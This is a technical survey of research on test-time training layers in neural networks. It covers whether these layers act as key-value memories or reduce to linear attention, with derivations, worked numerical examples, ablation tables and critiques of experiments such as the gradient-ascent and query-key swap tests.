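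For a second task, Schiffman trained three transformers to add numbers modulo 53, which a network can do by treating numbers as angles and rotating them. All three learned rotations, but at different sets of speeds. With further training under weight decay, the cores grew from about 15 dimensions to about 50, as the networks spread the same computation over more speeds. The number of dimensions needed to preserve performance stayed about the same, so a performance comparison would not have shown this change.

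He also applied the method to six language models, from GPT-2 Small to the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. In each, a single direction controlled whether the model chose a singular or plural verb, and reversing that direction reversed the preference. This is good evidence that the direction plays a causal role, but it doesn't show how earlier layers compute whether the subject is plural.

### What interventions add to a performance comparison

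Unlike comparisons with a retrained network, interventions examine the original trained network. They can also rule out an account of its computation that correctly predicts every ordinary output. For example, a network that adds x, y and z gives the same outputs whether it computes x + y first or y + z first. Replacing that first sum with its value from a run on (4, 5, 8) reveals the difference, if the network stores the sum as a separate internal value.

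Swapping intermediate values between inputs can test an account only if the account specifies what those values are. The claim that a residual network behaves like an ensemble specifies few, which is one reason lesions couldn't separate it from the refinement account. The gradient-descent account of von Oswald and colleagues specifies the part of each example's label that remains unpredicted after each layer. An experimenter could replace those remainders with those from another prompt and use the account to calculate what the next layer should do.

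But swap experiments still measure the network's output, under more conditions than before. Two accounts that predict the same result for every swap fit equally well, just as two accounts that predict the same drop in performance do. A swap can also combine values that never occur together naturally, as Grant and colleagues showed, so even a failed prediction doesn't always refute an account.

The mapping also needs controls, because a flexible mapping can raise the score much as extra parameters can help a competing variant. The experiments by Sutter and colleagues suggest fitting the same kind of mapping to an untrained network, testing the mapping on new content, and fitting a rival account under the same conditions. An account that scores well in the trained network but not the untrained one, still scores well on new content, and outscores its rival has much stronger support than one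 with a perfect score and no controls.

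## 2024 to February 2026: test-time training layers rewritten as linear attention

The gradient-descent accounts of attention concerned layers that nobody had designed to learn from the text they process. In *Learning to (Learn at Test Time)*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2024) built a layer for this purpose. Their test-time training (TTT) layer contains a small neural network, which it trains by gradient descent on every text it processes, even after the model's own training has ended. Later designers treated the layer as a memory that fills up as the model processes the text. In February 2026, Liu and colleagues argued that trained models do not use these layers as memories, and that a broad class of them can be rewritten as linear attention.

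### A layer that trains while it reads

As in attention, three learned matrices turn each token into a query q, a key k and a value v. The inner network f has weights W, called fast weights because they change during the text. For each token, the layer takes a gradient step on the loss

ℓ(W) = ‖f(k; W) − v‖²,

which trains f to predict the value from the key. It then passes the query through the updated network, and f(q; W) is the output for that token. At the start of the next text, W returns to its initial values. This process is the inner loop. The outer loop is the ordinary training of all other weights on next-token prediction. It also trains the matrices that produce the keys and values, so it determines what the inner loop has to learn.

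Suppose f is linear, values are single numbers, W starts at zero and the learning rate is 1/2. Each step then adds (v − W·k)k to W. Let two tokens share the key (1, 0) and have the values 3 and 5. The first step gives W = (3, 0). The second step predicts 3, which is 2 too low, so W becomes (5, 0) and the query (1, 0) returns 5, the newer value. If the layer instead computes both gradients at the starting weights, as batch gradient descent does, the steps add (3, 0) and (5, 0), and the query returns 8, the same as linear attention's running sum. Sun and colleagues prove that this batch version, with a linear f, equals linear attention for every input. The first version, which computes each gradient at the current weights, follows the delta rule.

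The ablation started from the linear-attention version of a model with 125 million parameters and added components one at a time. Perplexity started at 15.23. Learning the initial weights raised it slightly, to 15.27, but made later versions stable. Giving f a normalisation layer and a residual connection lowered it to 14.05. Updating W after every 16 tokens, instead of computing all gradients at the initial weights, lowered it to 12.35, the largest gain from any one component. Adding a learned inner learning rate and Mamba's surrounding design, which includes small convolutions, lowered it to 11.09.

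### The case for memory

On the memory account, the inner loop stores pairs of keys and values in the fast weights, and the query retrieves them. Minimizing the inner loss encourages this storage. Sun and colleagues checked that it occurs in the first three TTT layers of a trained model. Each gradient step lowered the inner loss, which fell further as the text went on but never reached zero.

Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni (2025), in *Titans*, developed the account furthest. They use "memory" broadly, so that linear attention's running sum also counts as one. They reasoned that a good memory should store surprising events, keep paying attention for a while after a surprise, and forget what it no longer needs. They measured surprise by the gradient of the inner loss. If M stands for the fast weights, each token triggers the updates

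S ← ηS − θ∇ℓ(M),

M ← (1 − α)M + S.

The first line is gradient descent with momentum, so a surprise also affects the updates for later tokens. The factor 1 − α makes old contents fade. The values of η, θ and α depend on the token. Behrouz and colleagues also used an inner network with several layers, arguing that a single matrix can store only linear relations.

They tested whether models could find a short piece of information hidden in a long irrelevant text. On one such task, with texts of about 16,000 tokens, four times as long as the training texts, their memory module succeeded 80.6% of the time without attention. An earlier TTT layer, Mamba2, and DeltaNet (a linear-attention model with the delta rule) all scored zero.

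| Memory module | Perplexity | Long-context accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 27.01 | 92.68% |
| Linear inner network | 28.49 | 85.34% |
| No momentum | 28.98 | 87.12% |
| No forgetting | 29.04 | 85.60% |
| No convolution | 28.73 | 90.28% |

The features suggested by the memory account helped, and they improved long-context accuracy more than the convolution did. This is good evidence that the account is useful for design, but weaker evidence that it describes what the layer computes, because momentum and forgetting would change how the layer mixes tokens even if the account were wrong. *Titans* also appeared without code, and *Titans Revisited* (2025) reports that the original results were difficult to reproduce because several design choices were left unspecified.

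### Designs that followed from it

LaCT, short for large-chunk test-time training, comes from Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Training Done Right*. It updates the fast weights once per chunk of 2,048 to a million tokens. This uses the hardware efficiently enough to allow much larger fast weights, up to 40% of the model's parameters. Its inner network is

f(x) = W₂[SiLU(W₁x) ∘ (W₃x)],

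where SiLU is a smooth relative of ReLU and ∘ multiplies matching entries. The loss is −f(k)·v, which rewards a large dot product between the prediction and the value. After each update the layer rescales the weights to a fixed length. LaCT can also use Muon, an optimiser that keeps the directions of a gradient matrix but gives them all roughly equal strength.

Zhang and colleagues found that larger fast weights, Muon and a nonlinear inner network all improved their models. Larger fast weights helped more as the text got longer, as one would expect if they act as a memory. Each layer of their language model also contains sliding-window attention, which processes nearby tokens, while the fast weights carry information from more distant ones.

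In *ViT³*, Han, Li and colleagues (2025) applied test-time training to image recognition with a network also known as ViTTT. Its inner network trains on the keys and values from an image's patches as a "mini-dataset". They trained a separate model for each design choice. Making the inner network four times as wide raised ImageNet accuracy from 78.9% to 79.6%, but adding a third layer lowered it to 77.5%. The deeper models also had higher training loss, so Han and colleagues attribute the drop to optimisation difficulties. The final ViTTT uses one gradient step per image, a constant inner learning rate and the same dot-product loss as LaCT.

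Papers that adopted these designs also described them in terms of memory. *ATLAS* (2025) uses the term "test time memorization" instead of "test time training" because nothing the layer learns carries over to the next text. In October 2026, *Universal Test-Time Training*, which builds on LaCT, still used "memory" for the function of the fast weights.

*Rethinking Expressivity and Efficiency in Test-Time Training* (August 2026) also shows that these layers can carry information for later use. It compares update rules in models with 1.3 billion parameters, trained on 2,000-token texts. A model using LaCT's rule found a hidden item in 51.6% of 8,000-token texts, compared with about 7% for a model with only sliding-window attention. The fast weights must have supplied the difference, but the score doesn't show whether they did so by matching a query to a stored key.

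### Four observations that don't fit

Liu and colleagues tested three models built from published code. The first was a LaCT language model with 760 million parameters, trained on educational web pages and evaluated on 2.5 billion tokens of books. They report training on 100 billion tokens, but their listed batch size and step count give about 21 billion at LaCT's usual text length. The second was a LaCT model with 114 million parameters that draws a scene from new camera positions, given two small photographs. Its score, PSNR, measures in decibels how closely the drawn image matches the real one. The third was a ViTTT model with 90 million parameters, trained for 60 passes over ImageNet. Han and colleagues used 300 passes and reached 82.6% accuracy at this size, so this baseline is less thoroughly trained.

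| Change | Design | Perplexity (lower is better) | PSNR (higher is better) | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 16.43 | 25.94 | 79.34% |
| Gradient ascent in the inner loop | Retrained | 16.19 | 25.85 | 79.61% |
| Keys used as queries | Probably retrained | 16.18 | 25.95 | 79.18% |

Running extra inner steps harmed both the frozen language model and the frozen view-drawing model. The harm grew steadily with the number of steps, even as the inner loss fell.

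Retraining the models with gradient ascent instead of descent in the inner update slightly improved two of the three scores and lowered the third by 0.09 decibels. If the layer had to store key-value pairs to work, this change should have ruined all three.

In a trained view-drawing model, each layer's queries and keys formed clearly separate groups when plotted with t-SNE, a method that arranges vectors on a plane so that similar ones lie close together. The inner network therefore learns from one kind of input and then has to respond to another.

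*Keys in place of queries.* Finally, Liu and colleagues passed each token's key, instead of its query, through the updated network. Scores hardly changed. They mention retraining only for the ascent test, but they probably retrained here too, because their explanation of this result relies on the model adapting to the change. It would also be surprising if the swap had so little effect in a frozen model, given how far apart the queries and keys were.

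The image results are more informative than the perplexities. In the view-drawing model, ordinary attention works only within a single image, so information about the photographs can reach the new view only through the fast weights. ViTTT has no ordinary attention at all, so in both models the TTT layers evidently still worked after the changes. In the language model, sliding-window attention could account for most of the score, and Liu and colleagues did not train a version without the TTT part to find out.

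NVIDIA's project page describes the ascent result as "impossible under a memorization interpretation". In the ICML conference summary for general readers, Liu and colleagues use milder wording, calling the picture of a temporary memory "incomplete". The milder wording fits the evidence better, since the view-drawing model clearly holds information about the photographs in its fast weights.

### One update written as attention

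Liu and colleagues' alternative account starts from an identity. It requires that the inner network end in a linear layer without a bias. Writing vectors as rows, one can then split the network into two parts,

f(x) = φ(x)W,

where W is the last layer's matrix and φ(x) is the output of everything before it. Let Wₜ and φₜ be the two parts before the layer reads a token with key k. By the chain rule, the gradient of the inner loss L with respect to Wₜ is

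φₜ(k)ᵀ ∂L/∂fₜ(k).

One gradient step with learning rate η subtracts η times this matrix. With g = −η ∂L/∂fₜ(k), the new matrix is

Wₜ₊₁ = Wₜ + φₜ(k)ᵀg.

The same step changes the earlier weights, so φₜ becomes φₜ₊₁. The layer then computes its output for the query q:

o = φₜ₊₁(q)Wₜ₊₁ = φₜ₊₁(q)Wₜ + (φₜ₊₁(q)·φₜ(k))g.

The last term is a dot product multiplied by a vector, as in linear attention. The effective query is φₜ₊₁(q), the effective key is φₜ(k), and the effective value is g.

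For example, let φₜ(k) = (1, 2), Wₜ = (3, 0), and the target value be 5. The network predicts 3. With the loss ½(f − v)² and a learning rate of 0.1, g is 0.1 × (5 − 3) = 0.2. The update changes W to (3.2, 0.4), and if φ stayed the same, the prediction for k would rise to 4. For a query with φₜ₊₁(q) = (2, 1), the updated network returns 2 × 3.2 + 1 × 0.4 = 6.8. The attention form gives the same result, adding 6 from the old matrix to 4 × 0.2 from the new token, where 4 is the dot product of φₜ₊₁(q) and φₜ(k). The value in the attention form is the scaled error 0.2, not the 5 that the layer was supposed to store.

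For a whole sequence, one repeats the step. Each token adds one product to W, so after token t

oₜ = φₜ₊₁(qₜ)(W₀ + φ₀(k₀)ᵀg₀ + φ₁(k₁)ᵀg₁ + … + φₜ(kₜ)ᵀgₜ).

This is linear attention's running sum with a learned starting point W₀. Momentum only rescales the values. For example, if each update includes half of the previous one, a token followed by two others contributes 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 = 1.75 times its original value g.

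The theorem assumes that the inner network's last layer is linear and that the network takes one gradient step per input. It doesn't cover the TTT layers of Sun and colleagues, because their inner network ends in a normalisation layer and a residual connection. Liu and colleagues expect the result to cover Titans and ATLAS but did not test either. ViTTT's gated inner network needs a separate derivation, in which the attention weight is q·k and the gates multiply the value and the output. For ViTTT's convolution, the attention weight between two positions is computed by comparing their 3 × 3 neighbourhoods.

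In the general formula, φ changes with every token, so the effective queries, keys and values depend on all the tokens the layer has processed so far. In ordinary linear attention, each comes from a fixed function of its own token's vector. "Linear attention-like", which Liu and colleagues also use in places, is therefore a safer description than "linear attention".

### Their explanations of the observations

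Liu and colleagues attribute the harm from extra inner steps to a mismatch with training, since the steps change the effective queries, keys and values. That explanation is plausible but also compatible with the memory account, since a memory may fail too when the rest of the network was trained for it to write only once. ViTTT supports the view that freezing caused the drop. When Han and colleagues trained models with one, two or three steps from the start, accuracy was 78.9%, 79.1% and 79.2%, though training diverged with four.

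A lower inner loss also doesn't necessarily mean more accurate storage. When the stored value is 3, LaCT's loss is −9 for a correct prediction of 3 but −18 for a prediction of 6. LaCT's weight normalisation limits how far the loss can fall this way, but the loss still doesn't measure accuracy.

Gradient ascent reverses the sign of g, but training can compensate by reversing the sign of the matrix that produces the values. With the dot-product loss, which all three tested models use, ascent with target −v makes exactly the same updates as descent with target v, so the reversed layer can still do what the original did. The same would be true of a memory. But with the squared loss of the original TTT layers, g contains the current error, and reversing its sign makes errors grow. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about those layers.

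The mismatch between queries and keys matters less under the linear-attention account. A query determines only the effective query, while a key determines both the effective key and the effective value, so there is no reason for the two to look alike. Liu and colleagues contrast this with standard attention, where they say queries and keys share one space. But even in standard attention, multiplying all the queries and dividing all the keys by the same factor leaves every score unchanged. A similar plot for a standard transformer would have been a useful control.

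Their explanation for the last observation is that a key used as a query still passes through a different network, becoming φₜ₊₁(k) while the stored key is φₜ(k), so the two roles remain distinct. There may be a simpler reason for the language model. They expected replacing queries with keys to cause trouble because each token would mostly match itself, but LaCT's language model reads from the fast weights before updating them with the current chunk, so a token's own key-value pair has not yet been stored. Karbevski and Mijoski's result also suggests that small transformers with ordinary attention don't need a separate query matrix, although the models they tested could still learn keys that differed from the queries.

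### Six steps to standard linear attention

The theorem shows that a complicated TTT layer has the general form of linear attention. It does not show that the complications are unnecessary. To test that, Liu and colleagues removed them one after another, keeping each change when they made the next:

1. Update only the last layer of the inner network, so that φ no longer changes during the text.
2. Stop rescaling the fast weights after each update.
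3. Replace the inner network with a single linear layer, so that the effective queries and keys are q and k themselves.
4. Remove the separate learning rate for each token. With the dot-product loss, the network can build this factor into the value.
5. Remove momentum, which leaves v as the effective value.
6. Remove Muon or, in ViTTT, a simpler normalisation of the gradient.

The remaining layer computes o = q(W₀ + Σ kᵢᵀvᵢ), which is standard linear attention apart from its learned starting matrix. Each of these steps changes the function the layer computes, unlike the steps of the theorem. The table gives the scores and the speed of the language model's TTT layer in millions of tokens per second. A dash means that the step did not apply to that model or that no parallel version was possible.

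| Version | Perplexity | PSNR | ImageNet accuracy | Speed, sequential | Speed, parallel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 16.43 | 25.94 | 79.34% | 4.30 | – |
| 1. Last layer only | 15.93 | 25.97 | 79.63% | 10.60 | – |
| 2. No weight normalisation | 16.31 | 25.93 | – | 11.02 | 30.18 |
| 3. Single linear layer | 16.23 | 25.71 | 79.39% | 12.95 | 49.69 |
| 4. No per-token learning rate | 16.12 | 25.70 | – | 13.31 | 53.99 |
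| 5. No momentum | 15.97 | – | – | 14.40 | 57.28 |
| 6. No Muon or gradient normalisation | 16.80 | 25.73 | 79.54% | 89.67 | 124.6 |

In their introduction, Liu and colleagues say the full reduction raised the language model's perplexity by 0.87 points, but in their results they say about 0.4. The first figure compares the final version with the best one (16.80 − 15.93 = 0.87, an increase of 5%), and the second compares it with the original (16.80 − 16.43 = 0.37, about 2%). The two figures for the view-drawing model, 0.24 and 0.2 decibels, differ for the same reason. In the introduction, they call the baseline for the larger perplexity figure "the full TTT model", but that model had already lost part of its inner loop.

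Updating only the last layer gave the best score on all three tasks, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that more thorough inner training makes a better memory. In the language model, removing Muon had the largest effect, raising perplexity by 0.83. Removing weight normalisation raised it by 0.38, while steps 3 to 5 lowered it by 0.34 in total. In the view-drawing model, only replacing the inner network with a linear layer made a sizeable difference, lowering its score by 0.22 decibels. ViTTT ended slightly above its original accuracy.

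Liu and colleagues report no repeated runs or error bars, so it is unclear which of the smaller differences are real. They also applied the steps in a fixed order, and removing a component early may have a different effect from removing it late. For example, they removed Muon only after the inner network had become linear, so the table does not show how much Muon contributes to a nonlinear one.

Some of these results agree with the papers that introduced the designs. Zhang and colleagues had also found that Muon helps the language model and that a nonlinear inner network helps with drawing new views. But they found that nonlinearity helps the language model too, even when the linear version had larger fast weights, while in the reduction a linear layer did slightly better. The two experiments don't directly contradict each other, because Zhang and colleagues' nonlinear network updated all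 its layers, the one in the reduction updated only its last, and the training data differed.

The practical gain is speed. After the first two steps, each chunk's contribution no longer depends on the state left by the previous chunk, so a computer can calculate many contributions at once and add them in any grouping. Weight normalisation prevents this because normalising a sum gives a different result from adding normalised terms. The parallel form ran the TTT layer up to four times as fast as the same version run sequentially. For version 2, the whole language model trained 1.19 times as fast, with similar loss. These gains don't depend on whether the layer is called "memory" or "linear attention".

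Liu and colleagues measured the language model only by perplexity, which may not reveal a loss of retrieval. In the ablation by Behrouz and colleagues, a linear inner network raised perplexity by about 5% but doubled the error rate on long contexts, from 7.3% to 14.7%. *Rethinking Expressivity and Efficiency in Test-Time Training* reports a larger loss in its own model, which sets momentum and forgetting separately for each token. Replacing these settings with one value per chunk cut success at finding a hidden item in 8,000 tokens from 95.4% to 6.8%. That model differs from LaCT, so the result may not carry over. But a reduced LaCT with nearly the same perplexity could still have lost much of its ability to retrieve, which the memory account was meant to explain.

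## March to October 2026: replies to the linear-attention account

Liu and colleagues claimed that a TTT layer can be written as linear attention, and that trained models don't use it as a memory. Replies over the following months qualified both claims. Critics questioned how closely the rewritten layer resembles linear attention. A proof from October showed that the most striking experiment, training with gradient ascent, could not have distinguished between the two accounts.

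### How close the rewritten layer is to linear attention

The earliest objection, from March 2026, is based on the fact that the effective queries, keys and values in the rewritten layer depend on every earlier token. The layer has the form of linear attention, a query multiplied by a sum of key-value products, but it isn't a standard linear-attention layer.

A very small inner network shows the difference. Let f(x) = u·x·w, where u is the first layer's weight and w is the last layer's. Both start at 1, the learning rate is 1, and the loss is the dot-product loss −f(k)v. Suppose the text repeats one token with key 1 and value 1. Each step adds u to w and w to u, so both go from 1 to 2 to 4. The effective key, u·k, is 1 for the first copy and 2 for the second, although the copies are identical. The output for the query 1 goes from 1 to 4 to 16. If u stayed at 1, as in linear attention with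 a fixed function, each copy would add the same amount and the output would go from 1 to 2 to 3.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that updating the earlier layers prevents a simple weighted sum over the history. They treat this as an obstacle to parallel computation and keep the name "linear attention".

The theorem also holds for any inner loss and any earlier layers, so it is weak evidence about what a particular layer does. An ordinary image classifier with a linear last layer, trained on one example at a time, satisfies the same assumptions. Its training images supply the keys and its scaled errors supply the values, much as in the older identity that Irie and colleagues used. This does not imply that the classifier learned nothing from its training images.

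The experiments support the claim better than the theorem does. When Liu and colleagues let the inner loop update only its last layer, the function applied to queries and keys became fixed, as in Katharopoulos and colleagues' linear attention, which removes the main ground for the objection. Yet this version had the best scores, and even the full reduction to plain linear attention raised the language model's perplexity by only about 2%. On these measures, the changing function that separates TTT layers from linear attention has no visible benefit, and an engineer could reasonably treat the layers as a kind of linear attention that takes more computation.

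But these models were retrained, so they don't show whether the earlier inner layers change much in an original LaCT model, or whether its output depends on those changes. An experimenter could find out by letting only the last inner layer update in a finished model and measuring how much the output changes.

### Orthogonalisation and the LaCT formula

LaCT's optimiser, Muon, creates a separate problem for the algebra. Muon *orthogonalises* each update. It factorises a matrix G as UΣVᵀ, where U and V contain perpendicular directions of length 1 and Σ contains their strengths, and returns

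M(G) = UVᵀ,

which sets every strength to 1. *Universal Test-Time Training* gives the order of operations in LaCT's language models: the layer adds up the gradients of all the tokens in a chunk, applies momentum, and only then applies Muon. If Gⱼ is the accumulated update at chunk j, with learning rate ηⱼ, the last layer's weights after chunk t are therefore

W₀ + η₀M(G₀) + η₁M(G₁) + … + ηₜM(Gₜ),

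leaving out weight normalisation. Each Gⱼ is itself a sum of key-value products from many tokens. Liu and colleagues instead arrive at

W₀ + M(φ₀(k₀)ᵀm₀) + M(φ₁(k₁)ᵀm₁) + … + M(φₜ(kₜ)ᵀmₜ),

where mᵢ is the value vᵢ multiplied by learning rates and momentum factors. This moves M inside the sum and applies it to each product separately, which is valid only if M is linear.

M isn't linear. Suppose a chunk contains two tokens, each with effective key (1, 0) and value (1, 0). Their products add up to a matrix with strength 2, which orthogonalising reduces to strength 1. Orthogonalising each product before adding gives strength 2. M also removes scale, since M(2G) = M(G). The learning rates inside mᵢ therefore have no effect in the rewritten formula, although they do affect the real layer.

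The formula is exact if the layer has no orthogonalisation. With orthogonalisation, a corrected version that keeps the learning rates outside M is exact when each update contains one token and there is no momentum. The update is then a single key-value product, which has rank 1, so M only rescales the key and value to length 1, and the layer becomes linear attention with normalised keys and values. M can also be applied token by token if the keys in an update are all perpendicular to one another and so are the values. A LaCT chunk has at least 2,048 tokens, so its keys and values would each need at least 2,048 entries to meet this condition.

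A weaker form of the claim survives. For any G,

M(G) = G(GᵀG)^(−1/2),

with the inverse taken only over directions in which G isn't zero. Since G is a sum of keys multiplied by values, M(G) is the same sum with every value multiplied by the matrix (GᵀG)^(−1/2). The layer still has the form of linear attention, but each effective value now depends on all the tokens in the accumulated update, including later ones in the same chunk. This matters for the language model, where removing Muon did more harm than any other step of the reduction. ViTTT doesn't use Muon, so the problem doesn't arise there.

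The proof of the parallel form also omits Muon, although several of the versions that Liu and colleagues timed still contained it. The conclusion still holds in this case because, once the earlier layers are fixed, the gradients of a dot-product loss don't depend on the current weights. A computer can therefore accumulate the gradients for all chunks, orthogonalise each result separately and then add them up.

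### Why the ascent experiment cannot rule out memory

With a dot-product loss, ascent on reversed values is the same as descent on the original ones, as the previous section noted. *Error Correction in Trained TTT Layers* (Hu, 2026; not the Hu who studied CRATE) proves a related symmetry that leaves the queries, keys and values unchanged. The layer's output is φ(q)WP, where W is the last layer of the inner network and P is the ordinary matrix that reads the result. Ascent starting from (W, P) and descent starting from (−W, −P), with the same φ, give identical outputs at every step.

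For a key k and value v, the loss is −φ(k)W·v. Its gradient with respect to W, −φ(k)ᵀv, doesn't contain W. Its gradient with respect to Θ, the weights inside φ, is proportional to W, so it changes sign when W does. Suppose that at some step the two runs have opposite W and the same Θ.

- Ascent changes W to W − ηφ(k)ᵀv. Descent changes −W to −W + ηφ(k)ᵀv, which is again the exact opposite.
- Ascent adds η times the gradient to Θ. Descent subtracts η times a gradient of opposite sign, so Θ changes by the same amount in both runs.

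The runs start with opposite W and the same Θ, so this relation holds at every later step. Their outputs, φ(q)WP and φ(q)(−W)(−P), are therefore always equal.

We can check this with the small network from before. Let u, w and P all be 1, the key and value 1, and the learning rate ½. One ascent step lowers u and w to ½, and the output for the query 1 is ½ × ½ × 1 = ¼. For descent, w and P start at −1 and the other values stay the same. One step moves w to −½ and u to ½, and the output is again ½ × (−½) × (−1) = ¼.

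Every model that uses ascent thus computes the same function as some model that uses descent. If the descent model stores and retrieves key-value pairs, so does the ascent model. The memory account therefore gives no reason to expect a model retrained with ascent to do worse, and the nearly equal scores fit the memory and linear-attention accounts equally well.

The symmetry may also hold for retraining. If the initial weights are as likely to be (−W, −P) as (W, P), and the outer optimiser treats both signs alike, training with ascent is equivalent to repeating training with descent from a different random start. The small gaps that Liu and colleagues found would be due to chance, and would give a rough idea of the noise in their other comparisons. In the language model the gap was 0.24 in perplexity, and three of the six steps in the reduction changed perplexity by less than that.

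The proof depends on several conditions:

- The inner loss is a dot product, and the inner network ends in a linear layer without a bias.
- The inner loop updates all its weights at once, with step sizes that don't depend on the signs of W and P.
- Any further operation on the gradients or weights gives the opposite result for the opposite input. Muon and the usual normalisations do, and so does momentum if it starts at zero.
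- The network reads the output through a linear P, and changing P's sign affects nothing else.

Both LaCT and ViTTT used dot-product losses in these experiments, but ViTTT has two parallel inner networks, a gated one and a convolution. Hu inspected the published code and found that the ascent option reversed only the gated network's updates, so the sign change in P must apply only to that network's output. Liu and colleagues describe the experiment as reversing all the fast-weight gradients, so the image experiment tests less than their description suggests.

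Hu's proof shows only that two models that perform equally well could be doing the same computation. Hu doesn't claim that separately trained models must end up doing so.

The argument fails for a squared-error loss because the gradient contains the layer's current prediction and so depends on W. For a linear inner network and a key of length 1, each descent step multiplies the error by 1 − η and each ascent step multiplies it by 1 + η. At η = 0.1, writing the same pair ten times reduces the error to 35% of its initial value under descent and increases it to 259% under ascent. An ascent experiment on such a model could therefore provide evidence about error correction.

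### Changing the updates of squared-error models

Hu examined the original TTT layers of Sun and colleagues in published models with 760 million and 1.3 billion parameters. These layers use a squared-error loss, which none of the models Liu and colleagues tested used. The interventions changed only the inner updates and left the ordinary weights fixed. Each version predicted the same 100,303 tokens of *War and Peace*, in separate stretches of 2,048 tokens.

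One intervention removes the part of the gradient that comes from the layer's current prediction. Removing it from a plain delta rule would leave linear attention's running sum. The published layers are more complicated because they normalise the prediction y before comparing it with the target t. The squared error is

½‖y − t‖² = ½‖y‖² − y·t + ½‖t‖².

At the start of outer training, normalisation keeps the length of y nearly constant, so only the middle term of the squared error can change, and the error behaves like a dot-product loss on the normalised prediction. During training, the normalisation layer learns a separate scale for each entry, which lets the correction reappear. In two trained models, the length of the prediction term averaged 0.27 and 0.25 of the length of the whole gradient, and in a third, whose inner network has a hidden layer, it averaged 0.32. These ratios don't measure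 the term's share of the layer's benefit.

| Change to the inner updates | Perplexity, 760 million | Perplexity, 1.3 billion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.77 | 11.34 |
| Prediction term removed | 13.15 | 11.68 |
| Prediction term removed, gradient size restored | 13.13 | 11.66 |
| Updates frozen | 54.18 | 50.56 |
| Gradient ascent | 2,595.69 | 1,530.27 |

Freezing the updates raised perplexity more than fourfold, so these models rely heavily on their fast weights. Ascent was far worse than no updates, because reversed updates supply misleading values to later layers as well as withholding information. This doesn't contradict the earlier ascent result, because Liu and colleagues retrained their models. Even a dot-product model would probably fail if someone reversed its updates without also changing the signs of W and P.

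Removing the prediction term raised perplexity by only about 3%, and restoring the gradient's size made little difference. This is some support for the linear-attention account, since most of the benefit remains without explicit error correction. However, the remaining update still depends on the current fast weights through the normalisation, so it isn't linear attention's running sum. Removing the term raised perplexity only slightly, or even lowered it, near the start of each stretch, and generally raised it more later on, as expected if uncorrected errors accumulate.

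A novel may also provide little occasion to replace an old value with a new one, which is where the delta rule should help most. Hu calculated how quickly a plain delta rule does this. Suppose it writes an old value r times under one key of length 1, then a new, perpendicular value r times. With q = (1 − η)ʳ, the output's cosine similarity to the new value exceeds its similarity to the old one by

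(1 − q)/√(1 + q²).

At η = 1, a single write replaces the old value completely. At η = 0.01, it takes about 80 writes of each value to reach a difference of 0.5. Linear attention's running sum never gives the new value more weight than the old one. In the 760-million-parameter model, the median of the corresponding step sizes ranged from about 0.001 to 0.04 across layers. This suggests slow correction, although the formula doesn't apply directly to layers with normalisation.

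Hu also ran a small comparison using retrained networks and a plain squared error. The network saw 12 labelled examples from eight classes and had to classify a new one. Over three seeds, accuracy was 79.47% with descent and 70.38% with ascent, while guessing would give 12.5%. Ascent did some harm, but much less than in the frozen models. This is probably because the fast weights start at zero, so the first ascent step writes −v instead of v, and the outer weights can learn to undo that. Errors grow only when keys overlap, as some must with 12 examples in eight classes. Both versions used the same training settings, so separate tuning might change the gap.

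These results have limits, most of which Hu lists. The language-model test used one famous book, which may have been in the training data, and did not include facts that change partway through the text. The intervention removed a learned offset along with the prediction, so the 3% can't be credited to error correction alone. The small classifier doesn't show whether a large model with normalisation could learn to use ascent.

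Interventions on a frozen model can also miss layers that are needed only for stable training. In *Anchor*, William, Li and colleagues (2026) converted the language model Llama-3.1-8B into a hybrid of TTT layers and attention over the last 512 tokens. Switching off the TTT updates in the first two and last four layers raised perplexity from 10.19 to 487.56, while switching them off in the other 26 layers gave a perplexity of 10.01. Yet when William and colleagues trained the model without TTT in those middle layers, the loss oscillated instead of falling smoothly.

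The rise to 487.56 is also hard to attribute to lost memory. A version with only the 512-token window averaged 73.5% on six commonsense tests, compared with 74.0% for the original Llama, so a model can handle short texts well without fast weights. Much of the increase probably came from disturbing layers that had adapted to the fast weights. The retrieval tests are more informative, with average accuracy of 29.6% for the window alone, 43.2% with a TTT module in every layer, and 75.6% for full attention.

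### The missing control for the query-key swap

Liu and colleagues had also replaced queries with keys and found almost no change in performance. They have since confirmed that they trained new models for this test, which their paper left unclear. They took the result as evidence against memory and in favour of linear attention, but did not make the same swap in a linear-attention model. Their result fits their account if the swap also barely changes that model's performance, but counts against it if performance gets much worse, because the two kinds of layer would then behave differently.

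Their explanation is that the updated inner network turns the key into something other than the stored key, which makes this control more useful. In the reduced versions, the inner network's earlier layers no longer change, so the transformed key and the stored key would be the same vector. If the explanation is right, the swap should do more harm in the reduced models than in the original. Their code already includes the models for this comparison.

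The closest published evidence comes from softmax attention. In *Do Transformers Need Three Projections?*, Kayyam, Gopal and Lewis (2026) trained transformers that used the same vectors for queries and keys. Compared with the standard design, average accuracy rose from 75.8% to 76.6% on five image tasks and fell from 75.8% to 72.4% on five small tasks with lists of digits. The drop was larger for reversing a list, from 52.9% to 47.5%. For language models, Kayyam and colleagues recommend keeping the queries separate.

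Using the same vectors for queries and keys makes the attention score between two tokens the same in both directions. That need not prevent a network from reversing a list, because the first and last positions have to attend to each other. The greater problem in that task may be that each token matches itself too strongly, which Kayyam and colleagues also observed. LaCT's language model largely avoids this self-matching because it reads from the fast weights before storing the current chunk. Two of the three models that Liu and colleagues tested work on images, where even softmax attention tolerates using the same vectors for both. Their result may therefore be better evidence about the tasks and the order of reading and writing than about either account.

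The separation between queries and keys in the view-drawing model also lacked a control. Informal measurements on GPT-2 Small suggest that the directions used by an attention head's query and key matrices overlap only slightly more than those of unrelated heads. If so, the separation isn't unique to TTT layers, and ordinary attention retrieves information despite it.

### Linear attention as a kind of memory

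Most later papers still described these layers as memories. *Fast Spatial Memory with Elastic Test-Time Training* (2026) describes the inner loop as compressing a growing store of keys and values into a "fixed-size neural memory". William and colleagues cite the linear-attention paper but call the fast weights long-term memory. In *T4CT* (2026), a robot-control model retrieves past observations from an "associative memory". Its layers fit the keys to the values by solving a regularised regression problem exactly, instead of taking one gradient step. That design relies on a better fit being useful, although extra inner steps harmed the models that Liu and colleagues tested.

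Other papers accept the link with linear attention but state it more narrowly. *Linearizing Vision Transformer with Test-Time Training* (2026) says that TTT reduces to linear attention when the inner network is a single linear layer and the loss is a dot product. *Vision-TTT* (2026) repeats Sun and colleagues' proof for a linear inner network that computes all its gradients at the starting weights. It adds that a network updated after every token has the form of linear attention only with adapted values.

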